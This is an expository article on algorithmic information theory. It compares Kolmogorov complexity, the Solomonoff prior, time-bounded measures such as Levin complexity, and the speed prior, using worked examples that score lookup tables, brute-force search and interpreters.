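# How the cost of computation changes which explanation of a behavior is simplest

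## Program length as a measure of simplicity

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information, and Chaitin a definition of randomness. The idea has since become a common way to quantify Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two equally good theories.

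Program length can also measure the simplicity of an explanation of behavior. We can write a behavior, such as the positions of a planet, the moves of a chess player or the answers of a calculator, as a string of bits. Any program that prints that string explains the behavior, at least in the thin sense that running the program reproduces it. Infinitely many programs do this, and the usual advice is to choose the shortest. But the shortest program may take so long that nobody could ever run it to the end. Several later measures therefore count running time as well as length, which can change which explanation is simplest.

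### Universal machines and Kolmogorov complexity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the theory first fixes a language. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, is a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Since each machine has a finite description, one can list them all as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A universal machine U can imitate every machine on the list. Given the number i followed by a program q, U outputs whatever Tᵢ outputs on q. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory.

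Programs must be self-delimiting, which means that U can detect where a program ends from the program's bits alone. As a result, no valid program is the beginning of another.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Running time appears nowhere in this definition.

A program of perhaps a few hundred bits can print a million alternating bits (010101 and so on). It needs an instruction to print "01", a loop, and the number 500,000, which takes fewer than forty bits even in a rather wasteful self-delimiting code. A sequence of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one sequence.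 So fewer than one sequence in 2ᶜ has a program that short. With c = 20, fewer than one in a million of the possible coin-flip sequences has a program shorter than 999,980 bits. For the rest, a program that contains the whole sequence and prints it is close to the shortest possible.

### What the additive constant hides

An obvious worry is that K depends on the choice of U. The standard answer is the invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (the English version of a 1965 paper), called the fundamental theorem. For every machine T there is a constant c, which depends on T but not on x, such that for all x

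K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + c

To prove this, suppose T is at place i on the list. Putting the code for i in front of the shortest program for x on T gives a program that makes U print x, and it is longer only by the length of that code. Any two universal machines can simulate each other in this way, so the lengths of their shortest programs for any string differ by at most a constant. In effect, the constant is the length of an interpreter, which lets one machine run programs written for the other.

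Kolmogorov supposed that the constant would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, for reasonable choices of machine, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes a definite number. That seems plausible for a novel, but a difference of hundreds of bits could reverse the ranking of two explanations only a few dozen bits apart. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that if two machines are fixed first, the difference per bit of data shrinks to nothing as the data grows, but if the machines are chosen after the data, the gap "can be literally anything". For example, a universal machine can have a particular sequence of a million coin flips wired in, so that a one-bit program prints them.

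The theorem also covers only program length. Its constant does not account for how much slower a program runs when one machine simulates another, even if the slowdown is severe.

### The Solomonoff prior

Choosing the single shortest program means throwing all the others away. Solomonoff kept them and gave each a weight. His prior, a probability for data before anyone has seen them, takes this form in Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*:

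M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

(Each program counts only up to the last bit that U has to read before it has printed x. Counting the continuations too would count the same program many times over.)

Bédard illustrates a closely related sum with a monkey typing random bits into a computer. The monkey has a chance of 2^(−ℓ) of typing any particular program of ℓ bits, and M(x) is the chance that whatever it types produces output beginning with x. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. For the million alternating bits, a 300-bit loop contributes 2^(−300), while the program that spells out the sequence contributes less than 2^(−1,000,000).

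In Solomonoff prediction, the probability that a 1 follows the string x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with a run of zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, so after ten zeros one expects another zero. This prediction depends on the choice of language. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the switching program is shorter, so the expected next bit is a 1.

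Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs is what makes M a good predictor. The main theorem in M's favor is that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. The theorem relies on M giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and many other weightings would work as well. The point seems right for the long run, but the weights matter before then. A result in the same chapter bounds the total extra error of such a mixture, compared with any one hypothesis in it, by minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's weight. With weights of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the hypothesis's length on the chosen machine, the bound is ℓ bits. M therefore makes little extra error in learning a short hypothesis, but in learning a long one it may make as many bits of extra error as the hypothesis's full length.

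No program can compute M. Sterkenburg gives a short argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a program could calculate M's predictions, we could use it to build a sequence by adding, at each step, a bit that the program gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence would be computable, and on every computable sequence the probability M gives to the correct next bit approaches one. But here that probability would never exceed one half, so the program cannot exist.

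K is uncomputable too. If it were computable, a program could search for the first string with complexity above some bound B and print it. Bédard counts the length of this program as a constant plus about 2 log B bits, which is less than B for large B. The string would then have a program shorter than B bits, which contradicts its complexity being above B. One can still approximate M from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the contribution of each one that prints x, but there is no general way to know how long to wait for the programs that have not printed x yet.

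Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for the theory. Computable approximations to M exist, but those that start from different machines need not converge with each other. The usual answer to the worry about the choice of machine therefore fails for any approximation that a person or a computer could run.

### Degenerate explanations

Some programs reproduce a behavior and score well on a measure but reveal nothing useful about how the behavior arises. Such explanations are degenerate, and there are four main kinds.

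A lookup table stores every answer instead of computing it. A table for adding two 32-bit numbers needs an entry for each of 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 6 × 10²⁰ bits, while a program that adds and carries takes perhaps a few hundred bits. The table is fast, since each question takes one retrieval, but nobody would learn what addition is by reading it. It is so much longer than the program that length alone is enough to reject it, and the choice of machine hardly matters. A table can still be the shortest program when it is small or the data have no pattern. If the behavior consists of five observations, listing them may well be shortest. A list is also shortest for coin flips, and this is the right result because they have no pattern to find.

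A brute-force search program can be very short but take far too long to run. A program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game needs little more than the rules and a loop, but in practice it would never finish choosing its first move. It is therefore useless as an account of how an actual player finds good moves. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, recall an example that Leonard Adleman gave in 1979, the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. This short description specifies the number exactly, but finding its digits requires factoring a 41-digit number. Today's computers do that easily, but a larger exponent would make the problem hard again while adding only a few bits to the description.

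Program length doesn't account for running time, so by this measure a slow search counts as simpler even when it is only trivially shorter than the alternative. Semenov and colleagues report a point that the physicist Charles Bennett made in 1988, that the shortest program for a string may be only a few bits shorter than one that simply prints it, and vastly slower.

An interpreter is a program that runs whatever program it receives, and it can be very short. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) describes very compact interpreters for two minimal programming languages. Tromp's entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, comes with a 232-bit interpreter for one of these languages, written in that same language. In a sense, those 232 bits explain every computable behavior, but only when given the right input, which contains everything specific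 to the behavior. The interpreter is therefore a short explanation only if the length of the input isn't counted.

### The program that runs all programs

The last kind needs no input at all. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible program on one big computer by interleaving their steps, a method called dovetailing. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second step of those that remain, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so if a program generates our universe, the history of our universe is somewhere in the output. The program that runs all the others is very short. One section of the paper is titled "All universes are cheaper than just one". In the 2003 paper, Schmidhuber wrote that the method "in a certain sense implements the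 simplest theory of everything".

It is an odd sort of theory. It contains every behavior, and so it predicts none. What it lacks is an index, a statement of where in the output to look, and the index is not free. Suppose that R is the program that runs everything, that i is the index of the place where the data x appear, and that r is a short routine for reading them off. Then R, i and r together make up a program for x. No program for x is shorter than K(x), so

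|i| ≥ K(x) − |R| − |r|

Because R and r are the same for all data, the index is at least as long as the best direct explanation, up to a constant. For a million coin flips, the index will be about a million bits long.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes the point with an even simpler theory, a string that lists the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). This string contains every finite string, including a full record of our universe in bits. But that record, read as a number u, is the u-th entry, so giving its position means writing out the whole record. Hutter therefore adds the length of a description of the observer's location to the length of the theory, and chooses the theory with the smallest total.

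Most locations take few bits to specify. Hutter estimates that picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, the Earth among the planets 3 more, and one person among seven billion 33. These are few bits to add to a theory that covers the whole visible universe. More generally, Tegmark (1997) notes in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* that a whole collection is often much simpler than one of its members, and that the information content rises when attention narrows to a single member.

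Counting the index does not quite rule out the program that runs everything, however. Hutter notes that for any ordinary theory q, "run all programs, and look at program q" is only a constant number of bits longer than q, though it takes far longer to run. Under Schmidhuber's 1997 schedule, the k-th program gets one step in every 2ᵏ. Even a twenty-bit program is about the millionth in a binary list, so the program that runs everything takes roughly 2^(1,000,000) steps for each step of that one. Schmidhuber knew this and remarked that the Great Programmer "does not worry about computation time".

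Measuring simplicity by program length therefore favors short programs no matter how slowly they run. Semenov and colleagues prove that there is no upper limit to this slowness. For any computable time limit t(n), a program can run every program shorter than n bits for t(n) steps, then print the first n-bit string that none of them has produced. Such a string must exist because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than there are n-bit strings. The program that finds it needs only the number n and a fixed amount of code, so it is roughly log n bits long. But no program shorter than n bits prints the string within the time limit, so the shortest program that does is, give or take a few bits, as long as one that stores the whole string.

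In the conclusion of his 1965 paper, Kolmogorov acknowledged that an important disadvantage of his new measure is that it ignores how hard it is to get from the program to the object. Some objects, he wrote, have very short programs that yield them "only as the result of computations of a thoroughly unreal duration". He said he intended to study how the necessary length of a program depends on the difficulty one is willing to permit, but he never published that study.

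## Four programs for one behavior, scored by four measures

Kolmogorov complexity scores a program by its length alone. Three common measures also count running time. The first excludes every program that misses a deadline, the second adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, and the third adds the running time itself. Which program is the simplest explanation of a behavior can depend on which of the three is used.

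### Three charges for time

Time-bounded complexity, K^t, works by deadline. It is the length of the shortest program that finishes within t steps:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) prints x within t steps }

Someone has to choose the time limit t in advance. Running time doesn't affect a program's score if it finishes within the limit, but a program that runs even slightly over is excluded. Usually t is a function of the length of the output x, such as its square. Fortnow explains in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* why it is better to base the limit on the length of the output than on the length of the program. A program of about log n bits can print n zeros in roughly n steps, which is fast for an output of that length but exponential in the length of the program.

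Levin complexity, Kt, has no deadline. The computer scientist Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, published the definition in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). He used natural logarithms, but with base 2 it reads:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ s : U(p) prints x in s steps }

K^t and Kt are easy to confuse. The t in K^t is a time bound that someone sets, while the t in Kt is just part of the name. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) define the two side by side in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* and point out that only K^t needs a time bound fixed beforehand.

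Linear-time complexity, KT, adds the number of steps itself. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, wrote it with a capital T because time weighs more heavily in it than in Kt. Adding the raw running time creates a difficulty, since any program that prints a string of a million bits needs at least a million steps just to write it down. KT therefore asks for one bit at a time:

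KT(x) = min { |p| + s : U(p, i) gives the i-th bit of x within s steps, for every i }

A program's running time can now be much shorter than the string's length. One can define K^t and Kt bit by bit in the same way, though Allender notes in *Ker-I Ko and the Study of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* that this makes little difference for Kt.

Unlike K, all three can be computed in principle. For K^t, one runs every program up to the time limit. For Kt and KT, a program that stores the string gives an upper bound on the score, and one can stop any other program once its time term alone exceeds that bound.

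### The device and its four candidates

Suppose a device takes a 20-bit input and returns a one-bit answer. For example, the input could encode a position in a simple game, with the answer indicating whether the player to move can force a win. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, so the complete behavior is a string of 1,048,576 answers. Goldberg and colleagues describe how a small circuit can compress such a string and still return any single entry on request. The programs below do the same job.

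It is natural to measure time per question. Allender describes a version of K^t that does this, due to the complexity theorist Ker-I Ko. It is the length of the shortest program that correctly answers every question on a given list within t steps each. Here the list contains all 1,048,576 inputs, and "steps" means the number a program needs for its slowest answer.

There are four candidates, and the figures for them are invented for illustration:

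- The lookup table stores every answer and adds 200 bits of code to fetch the right one. It is 1,048,776 bits long and takes 20 steps.
- The direct algorithm applies a formula to the position, as good players do in the game of Nim. It has 600 bits and takes 1,000 steps.
- The brute-force search contains little more than the rules of the game, and tries every line of play. It has 300 bits and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion.
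- The interpreter is a 400-bit program that runs the direct algorithm, written out as its input. Together they have 1,000 bits and take 20,000 steps.

Each measure is defined as a minimum over all programs, and another program might score lower than all four of these. The table below scores only these four, with logarithms rounded to the nearest bit and the lowest score in each column in bold.

| Program | K (length) | Kt | KT | K^t, limit 1,000,000 | K^t, limit 100 |
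|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,048,776 | 1,048,780 | 1,048,796 | 1,048,776 | **1,048,776** |
| Direct algorithm | 600 | 610 | **1,600** | **600** | too slow |
| Brute-force search | **300** | **340** | about 1.1 × 10¹² | too slow | too slow |
| Interpreter with direct algorithm | 1,000 | 1,014 | 21,000 | 1,000 | too slow |

The search scores best under both K and Kt, even though Kt counts running time. On a computer that does a billion steps per second, the search takes about 18 minutes to answer a question that the direct algorithm answers in a microsecond. Kt adds only 30 bits to the search's score for that difference, and the search is 300 bits shorter.

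The direct algorithm ranks first under KT, which is probably what most people would want. It also ranks first under K^t with a limit of a million steps, but the K^t result depends on the limit. Between 20 and 999 steps, only the lookup table qualifies. From 1,000 steps to just under 2⁴⁰, the direct algorithm ranks first, and from 2⁴⁰ on, the search does. Outside information can sometimes help choose a limit within the direct algorithm's range. If the real device answers in a thousandth of a second and its parts do at most a billion steps per second, a program that needs more than a million steps can't describe how it works. Without such information, choosing t nearly amounts to choosing which program ranks first.

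The interpreter never has the best score, because the direct algorithm is shorter and faster, and each of these measures gives a better score to a program that is both.

### Why a doubling of time costs one bit

Kt uses the logarithm of running time because there are 2ⁿ ways to fill in n unknown bits, so trying them all takes about 2ⁿ attempts. Suppose a programmer deletes n bits from a program and adds a loop that tries every possible replacement until one works. The program is now n bits shorter, apart from the loop, and up to 2ⁿ times slower. Kt subtracts n bits for the length and adds n bits for the time, so the program is no simpler by this measure. Under K, which ignores running time, the same change would look like a simplification.

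Levin states that an algorithm can list every x with Kt(x) = n in time exponential in n, and that, up to a constant, Kt is the smallest function for which this is possible. Fortnow gives the arithmetic for a search that runs all programs side by side and allots each program p a 2^(−|p|) share of the time. A program that needs s steps then finishes after about s × 2^|p| total steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is |p| + log₂ s. So Kt(x) is the logarithm of the time this kind of search takes to reach x when the searcher starts with neither the program nor the answer.

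This is why Kt penalizes the brute-force search so little. For the direct algorithm to win, the search would have to score more than 610, which means running for more than 2³¹⁰ steps, a 94-digit number. A search running at a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have used fewer than 2⁸⁹ steps, and would still win with a score of about 389.

The threshold of 2³¹⁰ steps is about how long it would take to guess the 300 bits by which the direct algorithm is longer than the search. Someone who had only the first half of the direct algorithm could try all 2³⁰⁰ possibilities for the rest, running each for 1,000 steps. The direct algorithm has the lower Kt only when the search is slower than this guessing, and a search through the lines of play of a small game is far faster. Someone looking for a program that works would therefore find the search more easily. But ease of finding is a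 strange standard for judging how an existing device arrives at its answers, since the device already has its program and only needs to run it.

The measure could give running time more weight. Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, treat the trade-off between program length and the logarithm of running time as an adjustable quantity, which they call "algorithmic pressure" by analogy with a gas. Program length corresponds to the gas's volume and log running time to its energy. If each doubling of running time in the example adds λ bits to the score instead of one, the search scores 300 + 40λ and the direct algorithm about 600 + 10λ, so the direct algorithm scores lower once λ exceeds about ten. Ten bits per doubling may well suit some purposes, but the argument from guessing doesn't support it, so it would need another justification.

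### When the lookup table wins

KT avoids the problem with the search by penalizing running time heavily. The search would need to answer within 1,300 steps to beat the direct algorithm under KT. But the heavy penalty also helps fast programs, and the lookup table is the fastest of the four.

With 20-bit inputs this doesn't matter, because the table is so long. Now let the device take 10-bit inputs. There are only 1,024 answers to store, so the table shrinks to 1,224 bits, including the same 200 bits of code. If all the other figures stay as they were, the scores are:

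| Program | K | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,224 | 1,228 | **1,244** |
| Direct algorithm | 600 | 610 | 1,600 |
| Brute-force search | **300** | **340** | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Interpreter with direct algorithm | 1,000 | 1,014 | 21,000 |

The table is the simplest program under KT. By length alone it is twice as complex as the direct algorithm, and it comes out simpler only because KT also counts running time. This result is somewhat fragile. The direct algorithm would be simplest again if shorter inputs let it finish in fewer than 644 steps, and with 11-bit inputs the table grows to 2,248 bits and is no longer simplest. But counting time always shifts the comparison towards programs that store answers and away from programs that compute them.

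Under KT, a slow enough algorithm can score worse than a large table. The table for 20-bit inputs scores 1,048,796, so a 600-bit algorithm scores worse if it needs more than about 1,048,200 steps. That is roughly a thousandth of a second on a computer that does a billion steps per second. Allender and colleagues prove a general version of this: KT(x) is never more than the length of x plus a small logarithmic term, because a program can always store x. So any program that takes more steps than roughly the size of the complete table scores worse than storing the answers.

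The ranking under KT also depends on asking for one answer at a time. Suppose the programs had to write out all 1,048,576 answers for the 20-bit device. If the direct algorithm works out each answer separately, it needs about a billion steps, while the table can be copied out in perhaps a million. The table would then have the better KT score by a factor of about 500. Under Kt, the same change adds about 20 bits to every score and leaves the order unchanged. Anyone who adds raw running time to program length therefore has to specify whether they are counting the time for one use of the program or for all uses.

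KT is closely related to circuit size, which may be more familiar. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its size is a common measure of how hard a function is to compute. Allender and colleagues show that KT and the size of the smallest circuit for a function are polynomially related, which means that each is at most a fixed power of the other, up to small terms. Roughly, this is because a circuit can't reuse its gates. If a program runs a loop a thousand times, the circuit needs a thousand copies of that loop, so its size reflects running time as well as description length. But the powers in the theorem go as high as the fourth, so two programs with similar KT scores could correspond to circuits of very different sizes.

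### What an interpreter costs

The interpreter takes 20 times as long as the direct algorithm. The extra time adds 19,000 to its score under KT but only log₂ 20, or a little over 4 bits, under Kt. Nearly all of the gap between the interpreter's Kt score of 1,014 and the direct algorithm's 610 comes from the 400 bits of the interpreter's own code.

If the interpreter comes with the universal machine, those 400 bits no longer count, and the interpreted and direct programs differ by only about 4 bits under Kt. Further layers also add little. Five stacked interpreters, each slowing down the one above it by a factor of 20, make the direct algorithm 3.2 million times slower, but the extra time adds only about 22 bits to Kt. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) describes a real construction in which an interpreter ends up interpreting itself n levels deep to compute n factorial.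 It takes exponential time where one would expect linear time, yet the slowdown would add to Kt only in proportion to n.

Some leniency is reasonable here because an interpreter adds bookkeeping to a computation without changing the method, and software can often remove that bookkeeping. Jones discusses partial evaluation, which combines an interpreter with a particular program to produce a program specialized to that task. For a simple programming language, the result runs at least as fast as the original program does without an interpreter. In the example, partial evaluation would turn the interpreter and its input back into something like the direct algorithm.

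It is worse to count the interpreter but leave out the program it interprets. The explanation then appears to be 400 bits long, and it beats the direct algorithm under K and, with a score of 414, under Kt. KT rules it out, at 20,400, but only because this interpreter is slow. An interpreter with a slowdown of less than 20 percent would score below 1,600 and win, so a time penalty does not protect against this error.

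### What depends on the machine

All of these figures assume a particular kind of computer, and running time depends on the computer much more than program length does.

The most obvious assumption is that the lookup table takes 20 steps, which requires random access, the ability to jump straight to any address in memory. On a machine that has to move along a tape one cell at a time, reaching the last entry of the 20-bit table takes about a million steps. This raises the table's Kt score by about 16 bits, which hardly matters, but under K^t with a limit of 100 steps, none of the four candidates now qualifies. The 10-bit table would need over a thousand steps, which raises its KT score above 2,200, so the direct algorithm wins if it still takes 1,000 steps. Allender and colleagues give their machine random access to its input, but remark that their main theorems also hold on sequential machines.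 Those theorems concern broad classes of problems and aren't affected by polynomial differences in speed, but such differences can easily affect the ranking of two particular programs.

The scores also depend on whether the machine must read the whole program before it starts. The table answers a question in 20 steps only if the machine can leave the rest of its million bits unread. If every bit of the program takes one step to load, KT in effect counts length twice. The 10-bit table then scores 2 × 1,224 + 20, or 2,468, and the direct algorithm wins again with 2 × 600 + 1,000, or 2,200. In Levin's definition, the machine receives the program's digits on request but in order, so it can't skip to a late entry without reading the earlier ones. Program length can affect running time even more strongly. The universal machine in *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) takes c²T steps to run a program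 of length c that would take T steps by itself. On that machine, the direct algorithm would need 360 million steps and exceed the limit of a million. Its KT score would rise by about 360 million, but Levin complexity adds only the logarithm of the slowdown, which is about 18 bits.

The scores also depend on how much work counts as one step. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) states a classical result, linear speed-up, that another machine can do the same computation faster by any constant factor, apart from the time it takes to read the input. Speeding up the direct algorithm tenfold gives about 120 steps and a KT score of 720, far below the 10-bit table's 1,244. The same change lowers the Kt score by only 3 bits. KT counts each step as one bit, but the theory doesn't specify how much work a step should contain. Measuring real systems also requires choosing a unit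 of time. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) adapts Levin's measure to language models that generate reasoning before they answer, and converts running time into an equivalent number of tokens, the pieces of text that such models produce.

The invariance theorem is weaker once time counts, because it relies on one machine simulating another, and simulation takes time. Allender and colleagues require a universal machine to be efficient, which for them means that it can simulate s steps of any other machine in at most a constant times s log s steps. Ignoring the constant, the direct algorithm's 1,000 steps become about 10,000. The effect on the three measures is very different:

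- Kt goes from 610 to about 613. In general a change of machine adds a logarithmic term at most. On the kind of machine that Levin originally had in mind, simulation costs only a constant factor in time, and the change in Kt is a constant, as it is for K.
- KT goes from 1,600 to 10,600. In general it can grow by a logarithmic factor.
- K^t may not change at all or may change enormously. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the direct algorithm qualifies on the first machine and fails on the second. Only the table remains, so the lowest score among the four jumps from 600 bits to 1,048,776.

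The usual remedy for K^t is to raise the time limit along with the machine's overhead. This helps prove theorems about all limits of a certain kind, but it doesn't show which limit is right for a particular device.

So Kt is the most robust of the three measures because it uses the logarithm of time, which also lets the brute-force search win. But it is robust only if the machines are reasonably efficient. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the simplest machines that can still run any program. Some of the smallest take on the order of t⁶ steps to simulate t steps of an ordinary Turing machine. The logarithm of t⁶ is six times the logarithm of t, so computing Kt on such a machine is like adding six bits for each doubling of time. The search would still win, with 540 bits against 660.

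For decades, the smallest known universal machines seemed to be exponentially slow, until Neary and Woods showed that they are not. If those machines had needed 2^t steps to simulate t steps of an ordinary machine, Kt would have added log₂ 2^t = t for time, the same amount KT adds on an ordinary machine. The direct algorithm would then have had the lowest score, 1,600 compared with a trillion.

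## The speed prior in sequence prediction

Levin complexity scores one program at a time, but predicting a sequence requires a probability for every possible continuation. The Solomonoff prior M supplies these probabilities, but no program can compute it, and it gives a slow program as much weight as a fast one of the same length. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable replacement, the speed prior, which gives less weight to data that take long to compute. He described it at length in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and again in a conference paper, *The Speed Prior* (2002).

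### A postulate about slow data

Unlike M, the speed prior limits the total probability of data that take long to compute. It rests on the postulate that all the data no method can compute within t steps have a combined prior probability at most inversely proportional to t. Data that need more than a trillion steps therefore share at most a trillionth of the total probability, up to a constant factor.

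Schmidhuber's case for the postulate starts with the assumption that a deterministic machine generates the data. In an account for the website Serious Science, he calls this more radical than Solomonoff's assumption, which only required the probabilities to be computable, so the data could be as random as coin flips. Schmidhuber argued in 2003 that such a machine would plausibly have limited resources, and that some data are much harder to compute than others.

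Schmidhuber's 2000 paper puts this argument in terms of a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe. A sensible Great Programmer would use the most efficient method available, a search over programs in phases that each take about twice as long as the one before. Long computations seem less likely than short ones, so later phases should have lower probability, and he halves the probability with each phase.

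The weakest step is the assumption that each phase is half as likely as the one before. The argument supports some decrease in probability, but it doesn't determine the rate. The postulate would still hold if each phase were a hundred times less likely than the one before, but it would fail if each were only one percent less likely. Halving is convenient because every phase then uses the same expected amount of computation, but that isn't evidence about how universes come into being.

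### GUESS, one toss at a time

A randomized procedure called GUESS turns the postulate into a definition. It uses a fair coin and a universal machine that starts with no program.

1. Toss the coin until it comes up heads. If that happens on toss number i, the time budget is 2^i steps.
2. Run the machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to supply the bit, and halve the budget.
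3. Stop once the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

The original speed prior, S_Fast(x), is the probability that the output of GUESS begins with x.

Suppose that a three-bit program prints x in 10 steps. Supplying its three bits divides the budget by eight, so the budget must start at 80 steps or more. Budgets are powers of two, so the smallest that suffices is 128 steps. A budget of at least 128 requires the first six tosses to be tails, which has a 1 in 64 chance. The next tosses must then produce the right three bits, which has a 1 in 8 chance. This program therefore contributes 1/512 to the probability of x.

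In general, a program of ℓ bits that takes s steps needs a starting budget of at least 2^ℓ × s. The chance of getting a budget that large is 1 in 2^ℓ × s, to within a factor of two. The chance of guessing all the program's bits is 2^(−ℓ), so the chance of both is about 2^(−2ℓ)/s. Length counts twice because each bit has to come up correctly and also halves the remaining budget. Schmidhuber halves the budget so that continuing the program with a 0 and continuing it with a 1 get equal shares of the time.

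Every run of GUESS ends, but the average step budget is infinite. A budget of 2 steps has probability 1/2, a budget of 4 has probability 1/4, and so on without limit, so each budget adds one step to the average. In a version from 2003, the budget starts at one step, and each time it runs out, a coin toss either doubles it or ends the run.

### Counting length once or twice

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the formula for S_Fast and proposed a variant, S_Kt, that counts length only once:

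S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / s(p)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / s(p)

Both sums run over the programs p whose output begins with x, and s(p) is the number of steps p takes to print x. ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. S_Kt weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its Levin score, which is the program's length plus the log of its running time.

S_Kt also satisfies the postulate. If no program can print x within t steps, then every program p that prints x takes s(p) > t steps, so it contributes less than 2^(−|p|)/t to the probability of x. The terms 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1, because no program is the beginning of another. So all the data that no program can print within t steps have a total probability below 1/t.

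A program's score under S_Fast is minus the base-2 logarithm of its weight, which equals twice its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Of the four programs for the 20-bit device, the brute-force search scores 640 and the direct algorithm 1,210, so the search still wins. Its lead is 570 bits, compared with 300 by length alone and 270 under S_Kt. The lead is larger because counting length twice adds 300 bits to it, while the difference in running time removes only 30. Halving an S_Fast score makes it easier to compare with Kt, because the result is length plus half a bit for each doubling of running time, where Kt adds a full bit. The search would lose only if it took more than 2⁶¹⁰ steps.

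This seems to conflict with a theorem that slower programs lose all influence as the sequence grows, which Schmidhuber proved for S_Fast and Filan and colleagues proved for S_Kt. Suppose that a program p prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, and that g(n) grows faster than f(n). Under S_Kt, all the programs that need at least g(n) steps have a combined weight of at most 1/g(n), while p alone has a weight of at least 2^(−|p|)/f(n). The ratio of their weight to p's is therefore at most 2^|p| × f(n)/g(n). The factor 2^|p| may be large, but it doesn't depend on n, so the ratio goes to zero as n grows.

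There is no conflict, because the theorem applies only when the gap in speed keeps growing. Suppose the n-th bit of the sequence is the device's answer to an n-bit question. Suppose also that the search takes 2^(2n) steps to find that answer and the direct algorithm takes n³/8, which matches the earlier figures for 20-bit questions. The direct algorithm then outweighs the search after about 160 answers under S_Kt and about 315 under S_Fast. But if every question has 20 bits, the search stays about a billion times slower however many questions we ask, and it always keeps the greater weight.

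### How well the two priors predict

Before 2016, nobody had shown how well a predictor based on a speed prior would do, except on data drawn from a similar prior. Filan and colleagues proved the first general bounds, which are easiest to follow for deterministic sequences. Suppose that a program of ℓ bits prints the first n bits of the sequence in s steps. Then S_Kt gives those n bits a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ)/s, since that is the contribution of this one program. At each bit, call the error one minus the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came next. The probabilities given to the successive bits multiply to S_Kt(x), and it follows that

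total error ≤ −ln S_Kt(x) ≤ ℓ ln 2 + ln s

If s is a polynomial in n, the last term grows only logarithmically in n. The bound for the Solomonoff prior lacks that term and stays at about k ln 2 for a sequence with a k-bit description, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) note in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*.

The additional error is small. For a 600-bit program that prints n bits in n³ steps, the bound on the total error over a million bits is about 416 with the Solomonoff prior and 457 with S_Kt. With S_Fast it is about 873, up to a constant, because the program's length counts twice. If a predictor always guesses the more likely bit, its number of mistakes is at most twice the bound, since each wrong guess adds at least one half to the total error. With either speed prior, the number of mistakes therefore grows at most logarithmically with the length of any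 sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time.

The main theorem covers random data. Let μ be the distribution the data come from, and suppose that a polynomial-time program can compute μ to within a constant factor. Compare the S_Kt predictor with an ideal one that knows μ, and let each prediction cost between 0 and 1. If the ideal predictor's expected loss over n predictions is L, the S_Kt predictor's expected loss exceeds it by at most

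2D + 2√(L × D), where D grows no faster than log n

For coin flips L is about n/2, so the extra loss can grow as √(n log n). Per prediction, it still shrinks to zero.

The proof turns the distribution into a compression scheme. It lays out all strings of n bits as intervals on the line from 0 to 1, with the interval for each string x as wide as its probability μ(x). About −log₂ μ(x) binary digits are enough to specify a point inside that interval, and a machine can decode x from those digits in polynomial time. So x has a program of about that length that runs in polynomial time, and S_Kt(x) is at least about μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. D is the expected logarithm of the ratio between μ(x) and S_Kt(x), so it grows only logarithmically. An earlier theorem of Hutter's then gives the loss bound.

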